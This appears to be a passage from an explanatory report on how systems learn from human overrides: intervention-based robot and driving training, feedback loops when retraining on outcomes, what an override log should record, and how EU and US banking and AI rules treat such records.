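A person who supervises a robot or a self-driving car overrides it by taking control. A common method, HG-DAgger, trains the machine to imitate what the person did during each takeover. The machine may also be able to learn from when the person takes over and when she leaves it alone. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when people intervene, so that a robot can learn from both.

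When a supervisor does not take over from the machine, that is a kind of acceptance, and it is just as ambiguous. She may approve of what the machine is doing, or she may be looking elsewhere. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) points out that people may also become less attentive as the machine improves.

If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before a drifting car hits a tree, the recording shows how to swerve away from a tree but not how to avoid drifting. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such delays with a simulated humanoid robot and a programmed supervisor. With the same amount of training data, the robot scored 4,165 on average when the supervisor took over early and 3,343 when it took over late.

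Earlier work by Spencer and colleagues treated the moments just before a takeover as bad and other moments without one as good. This labeling is less reliable when the supervisor reacts late, because the car may have been drifting for some time, and the early part of the drift would count as good driving.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask supervisors to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). They treat the rating as the amount of accumulated error the supervisor would tolerate. If one stretch of driving led to a takeover at a tolerance of 3, and another did not at a tolerance of 2, the first must have contained more error. If the tolerances were 1 and 3, either stretch could have been worse, so the method doesn't compare them. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate which individual actions contributed most to the error.

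The researchers tested the method in three driving simulations with human supervisors. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Treat moments before takeovers as bad | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Take account of delay ratings | 34% | 24% | 40% |

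The ratings had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the delay they had asked supervisors to aim for, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. The advantage was also largest on the highway, where they had collected more than 2,200 takeovers. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) likewise identifies timing as a key influence on training data quality in systems where software decides when a person should take over.

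Real supervisors also differ from the simulated ones often used to develop these methods. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions immediately before takeovers were about as good as those at other times. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over a longer period, so blaming the last action before a takeover would often be a mistake.

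People's corrections were also worse than the demonstrations they gave of the same tasks. By the end of training, the robot's choices were on average at least as good as the human corrections at the same points. One reason was that a task could often be done in more than one way, such as by gripping an object from the left or the right, and people sometimes corrected the robot towards a different method. These comparisons depend on a reference controller that the researchers trained to judge how good each action was.

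Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to try similar ones, but success at the task determines which actions it keeps. They calculate the bonus separately from the long-term value of each action. Otherwise, the bonus would spread to the moments before the takeover and reward the mistakes that caused it.

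They compared this with the strongest alternative method on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, compared with none using the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 trials, compared with 30%. A robot can try a suggestion many times to see whether it works, but a bank can't test an officer's refusal this way.

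### When using the model changes the data

Training on outcomes avoids copying the operators' mistakes, but the model's recommendations affect those outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model learns from old records that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of test results deteriorate. It alerts staff to any risk above 20%, so they treat these patients early, and only 10% deteriorate.

A model retrained on the new records would estimate the risk at 10% and stop the alerts. Without the early treatment the alerts prompted, 40 in 100 patients would deteriorate, as before. In the new records, 90% of alerts would also look like false alarms, partly because early treatment had prevented deterioration. Combining equal amounts of old and new data gives a risk of 25%, which keeps the alerts going, but adding a second year of treated patients would reduce it to 20% and stop them.

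The hospital needs to predict what would happen without treatment. It can learn this from patients whose alerts staff overrode, if it adjusts for how staff chose those patients, or from records made before the alerts began.

In lending, retraining on outcomes corrects errors in only one direction. If the model is too optimistic about some group, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the estimate. But suppose the model puts another group's default risk at 25% when it is 10%. It recommends refusal, the officers follow the recommendation, and the lender gets no repayment data with which to correct the estimate.

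Overrides can break this cycle. The hypothetical lender's only direct evidence about the 300 applicants the model would refuse comes from the 60 loans officers made to them anyway. Officers probably chose the safest of these applicants, but an override that reveals an outcome may still be more useful for retraining than the officer's opinion alone.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. If clinicians are used to making few referrals to cardiologists, their overrides train the system to recommend fewer. Clinicians can't accept or override a recommendation that no longer appears, so the override rate falls and the system seems to be working well, while some patients who need a cardiologist don't see one. They suggest occasionally bringing back recommendations that the system has dropped and checking them against clinical guidelines.

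Sometimes a decision helps produce the outcome that seems to justify it. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of doctors who expect a patient to do badly and withdraw treatment, which makes a bad outcome more likely. The decision and the outcome then agree, but neither is a reliable label, so combining them doesn't help.

Retraining a model on its own output can sometimes help. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) describes deployed models that retrain on some of their own predictions, with steps to correct likely errors. These models generally did better on unfamiliar data than models that never updated. This kind of retraining is most likely to work where predictions are usually right and don't affect the true answer. The second condition holds for labelling photographs but not for deciding whom to treat, because treatment can change the outcome being predicted.

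### Checking a retrained model

An organisation can measure how misleading its labels are by having independent reviewers establish the right answer for a sample of cases. The sample has to include acceptances. In the first example, checking only the overrides would reveal the 18 wrong overrides but none of the 60 errors that operators accepted.

If reviewers examine all 58 overrides and a random 200 of the 942 acceptances, they should find about 13 errors among the 200, which suggests about 60 among all 942, with a standard error of 16. Adding the 40 errors that operators corrected gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the misleading 94.2% acceptance rate.

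The reviewers should not see the recommendation or the original decision, as in the blind second review described earlier. If the correct answer later becomes known, as with a confirmed diagnosis, the organisation should use it instead of the reviewers' opinion.

The organisation also needs an evaluation set that it never uses to train the model or to choose between versions. If it tests 20 versions on the same cases and keeps the one with the highest score, luck will have inflated that score, so measuring the chosen version's accuracy requires fresh cases.

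The evaluation set also has to be large enough to show an improvement. A model that perfectly reproduced the operators' decisions in the first example would change 58 recommendations per 1,000, 40 for the better and 18 for the worse. On 1,000 evaluation cases, it would be expected to make 22 more correct recommendations than the original model, with a standard error of about 7.6. On 200 cases, the expected gain is 4.4 with a standard error of 3.4, so the better model could easily look no better than the original.

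A hospital should draw its evaluation set from patients whose care the alerts didn't affect, such as those treated before it introduced the model, and replace the set as treatments and patients change. This is harder for a lender, whose evaluation set will have outcomes only for approved applicants unless it lends to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Without that sample, a retrained model could get better at judging approved applicants while getting worse at judging everyone else.

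## What should be logged, and what does the law require?

Logs often cannot be used to answer a question because they lack a fact that the software could easily have saved, such as which version of the model made a recommendation. Nobody can reliably reconstruct such facts a year later. Singh and colleagues therefore advise designers of clinical systems to record overrides in a structured form from the first patient, because adding the structure later is much harder.

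### One complete entry

Suppose the invented lender asks its officers for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. A full entry for one of those cases might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps an analyst do |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, with the income, debts and payment history the model received | Match similar cases, or run a later model on old ones |
| Model version | 3.2 | Separate changes in the model from changes in the officers |
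| Score and threshold | Default risk 14%; approve below 20% | Separate close calls from sharp disagreements |
| Recommendation | Approve $8,000 | Find the overrides |
| First judgement | Refuse $8,000, March 3, 2025, 10:41 | Separate agreement from deference |
| Display | Recommendation appeared at 10:42 | Check that it came after the first judgement |
| Visible to the officer | Credit file, pay slips and score, with no explanation of the score | Work out what only the officer knew |
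| Final action | Lend $3,000, at 10:49 | Attach the outcome to the right decision |
| Reason | Employer is cutting jobs (applicant, by phone) | Find facts to add to the model |
| Officer and workload | Officer 17; 12 cases waiting | Compare officers, and see whether haste changes decisions |
| Assignment | Next free officer of 6 on shift; 10% chance of a first-judgement request | Judge whether officers saw similar applicants |
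| Outcome | No default by March 3, 2026, when follow-up ended | Compare loans over equal periods |

The final action matters because the officer lent $3,000 instead of the $8,000 the model recommended. If the log recorded only "rejected", an analyst might count this applicant as someone who got no loan, or credit the model with a successful $8,000 loan that the bank never made. Even the full entry doesn't show whether the officer was right to lend less, because a borrower who kept up payments on $3,000 might still have defaulted on $8,000.

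The times help show how much attention the recommendation got. An officer who decides two seconds after it appears has probably not checked it. A gap of seven minutes is harder to interpret, since she may have been reading the file or taking an unrelated call.

The workload field can show whether officers override less when the queue is long. If they do, and applicants in busy and quiet hours are otherwise alike, haste is a likely explanation. The assignment field should record the rule that sent the case to this officer and who else was on shift. Sending each case to the next free officer supports a comparison between officers, but sending self-employed applicants to a specialist does not, because the specialist's cases differ from the others'.

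A blank outcome could mean that the borrower repaid, that the loan is still running, or that nobody checked. The log should therefore record a status and a date. Otherwise an analyst might count a two-month-old loan as a success when it has barely had time to default.

Singh and colleagues propose a shorter record: the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the later outcome. They call this the minimum for a system that learns from its users. The record has no field for the model version, when the recommendation was shown, the clinician's judgement before seeing it, or how the patient came to that clinician. A hospital would need these fields to tell agreement from deference or to compare its clinicians fairly.

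### Gaps that spoil a log

Some cases never reach the model. Suppose the lender's officers decide 50 applications without running it because they expect to disagree. The log shows 130 overrides in 1,000 cases, or 13%. If they had run the model on those 50 and overridden it every time, the rate would have been 180 in 1,050, or 17%. The lender can capture these cases by opening a log entry when an application arrives instead of when the model runs. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) likewise expects the large euro area banks it supervises to identify and explain any loans that lack a rating, and to check for them at least once a year.

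The log should also keep every run of the model on a case. Otherwise it would not show that the Virginia pretrial officer changed a defendant's answers and kept the more convenient result.

Recommendations that nobody answers cause a different problem. Suppose a programming agent shows 1,000 permission prompts, and users approve 900, reject 30 and leave 70 unanswered. The approval rate is 90% of all prompts but 97% of answered prompts. A user who doesn't answer may disagree with the prompt or may have lost the connection. In lending, the applicant may have withdrawn. The log needs a separate status for each of these cases, because counting them all as overrides or dropping them means guessing why nobody answered.

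An unrecorded change to a model can look like a change in how staff make decisions. Suppose the lender lowers the model's cut-off from a 20% default risk to 15% without recording the change. An officer who always refuses applicants at 17% was overriding the model before the change and is accepting its recommendations afterwards. If she sees 30 such applicants a month, her overrides fall by 30 a month although she decides as before, and her manager may attribute the fall to a training course. For models that use machine learning, the ECB considers it best practice for a bank's systems to track versions, so that the bank can replicate what the model did.

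Following up outcomes only after overrides can make the overrides look worse than they were. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients come to harm, whether or not the doctor overrode the model. Nurses phone all 100 patients whose doctors overrode it and learn of 5 harms. For the other 900, the hospital relies on readmission records, which show only 27 of the 45 harms. The harm rate then appears to be 5% after overrides and 3% after acceptances. Phoning a random 100 of the other patients would correct this error, but not the confounding from how doctors choose which recommendations to override.

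### Detail and effort

Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. They consider even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation intolerable in a busy system. For 500 recommendations, ten seconds each would add up to about 83 minutes a week.

Their design limits the clinician's input to one or two clicks to accept, modify or reject a recommendation. If she modifies a prescription, the system saves both the recommended and the chosen drug, dose, route and frequency as data. If she rejects the recommendation, the system links it to what she does next for the same patient. When the outcome becomes known, perhaps months later, the system adds it to the same record.

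Automatic linking saves typing but involves some guesswork. A doctor who rejects a drug on Monday and refers the patient to a cardiologist on Thursday may have preferred the referral all along, or she may be responding to a test result that arrived on Wednesday. The hospital could ask her to confirm the link in a random sample of cases to learn how often the software links the wrong action. At ten seconds each, 25 confirmations a week would take about four minutes.

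The software can fill in most of the other fields automatically, including the version, score, times, workload and assignment. Only the first judgement and the reason require extra work from staff. Because reason codes are often unreliable, a considered explanation in a random sample of cases is probably more useful than a compulsory code in all of them. Singh and colleagues warn against recording overrides only as unstructured text, but the alert review at Partners HealthCare showed that an optional comment box is still worth having.

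### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the start of this duty has been postponed to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. For systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, it has been postponed to August 2, 2028.

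Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, specifies the purposes of the log rather than its fields. The log must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features have a more specific list, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* summarises as the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list applies to a credit score, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require a lender's system to log the officer's first judgement, her final decision or her reason.

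Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stay aware of the danger of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to record overrides.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to competent people and to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires.

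Article 26's six-month minimum is too short for many of the comparisons in earlier sections. The lender above waits 12 months to see whether a borrower defaults, and the parole study in Georgia counted rearrests over three years. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months could comply with Article 26 but lose its record of the recommendations before it learned the outcomes.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Its reason is that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised, rather than from a single bad output. This is the researchers' interpretation of the law, and regulators may accept less logging. The point about evidence is sound, since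 a log of model outputs alone doesn't show what the person decided in response to each proposal.

### What banking supervisors expect

European rules are more demanding for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as quoted in a bank's question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires these banks to document overrides and the staff responsible. They must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including separately for each person who overrode a rating.

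Under the ECB's guide, an override is a change to a borrower's risk rating or to an input to the model that produces it. An officer who accepts the rating but refuses the loan has not made an override in this sense. The ECB says overrides are less likely in retail lending, where the process is highly standardised.

The ECB expects banks to record each decision in the rating process, including interim ratings, and the reason for any override. It also expects them to compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and to look for causes that recur often enough to justify changing the model.

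That comparison resembles scoring a planner's forecast against the software's, because the same outcome can test both ratings. Suppose a model puts the default risk of 2,000 firms at 4%, analysts lower it to 2%, and 60 firms (3%) default. The analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, but they lowered the estimate too much. The bank that wrote to the EBA describes this pattern as a distortion that it should correct.

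The test covers only firms that received loans. A better rating may also bring a lower interest rate, which could itself make default less likely.

The ECB's guide treats too many overrides as a possible sign of a weak model. But if overrides don't consistently improve accuracy, the bank should restrict them. The bank therefore has to look at borrower defaults before deciding whether to change the model or restrict overrides.

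The requirement to assess individuals is harder to meet, because defaults are rare and one person's record is short. Suppose an analyst has raised the ratings of 40 borrowers, each with a 3% chance of default. The chance that none of them defaults is 30%, and it would still be 8% if each borrower's true risk were 6%.

Old overrides also lose some of their value when the model changes. The EBA's answer to the bank separates changes to inputs from changes to final ratings. If an analyst replaced an input that the new model still uses, the bank should carry the replacement over. If a changed final rating is no longer appropriate, for example because the new model uses different rating grades, the bank must adjust its estimates where it can and add a safety margin for the uncertainty. To do this, the bank needs a log that records whether the analyst changed an input or the final rating, not only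 that an override occurred.

In the United States, the 2011 guidance (FDIC 2024 version) told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to "track and analyze override performance". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it and doesn't mention overrides. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and software agents.

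The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It announced that the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Until they issue something further, the model risk guidance gives US banks little direction on override records.

The European banking records come closest to supporting the inferences in this report, because they contain interim ratings, reasons, names and loan performance. But neither the regulation nor the ECB's guide requires banks to record an analyst's judgement before she sees the model's rating, or the rule used to assign her the case. A bank that wants to measure deference or compare analysts fairly would have to record both.

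### Privacy and its limits

A detailed log contains personal information about both the people whose cases it describes and the staff who decided them. The ECB reminds banks to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation when they build models from data. The regulation generally requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A lender should therefore decide in advance which comparisons it will make and estimate how long the outcomes will take to appear.

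The lender can often record less detail without weakening the analysis. "Employment at risk" may serve as well as a reason as a note that names the employer and describes the phone call. The lender can also replace officers' names with numbers and give the key to someone outside their line of management. But if only six officers work a shift, a manager with the staff rota might still work out who Officer 17 is. Removing the numbers would protect officers better, but then nobody could compare one officer with another, and EU banks must record who was responsible for each overridden rating.

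### When staff know that someone is counting

Expecting a review made Almog's participants reject more advice, but monitoring at work can also push staff to accept more. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps, and they treat falling override rates as a sign of progress. Their system rates clinicians by how well it predicts their decisions, so a clinician could improve her rating by accepting more recommendations.

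They describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking critically. The system could detect this in principle, but only after enough outcomes had accumulated. In the EU, such a dashboard would probably count as a high-risk system itself, because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Article 26 also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

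Limits on overrides can distort the record too. The ECB expects banks to set a maximum share of ratings that staff may override, and to be stricter about overrides that make a borrower look safer. Suppose a bank sets the limit at 10%, and an analyst who rates 100 firms a month disagrees with 14 of the automated ratings. She changes 10, and the log shows the other 4 as acceptances. The bank could let her record the overrides she wanted but could not make, as Zalando did when it logged managers' proposed discounts before blocking some of them.

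An organisation can measure how much counting its staff's overrides changes their behaviour. The lender could start reporting individual override rates in a random half of its branches and tell the officers there when it begins. If the rate falls to 9% in those branches and stays at 13% in the others, then, chance aside, counting has reduced overrides by 4 per 100 recommendations. The lender would still need outcomes or blind reviews to judge whether the prevented overrides would have been good ones. It should also log the date counting began in each branch, since an analyst who pooled earlier and later entries could mistake the effect of being watched for a change in the model or the applicants.
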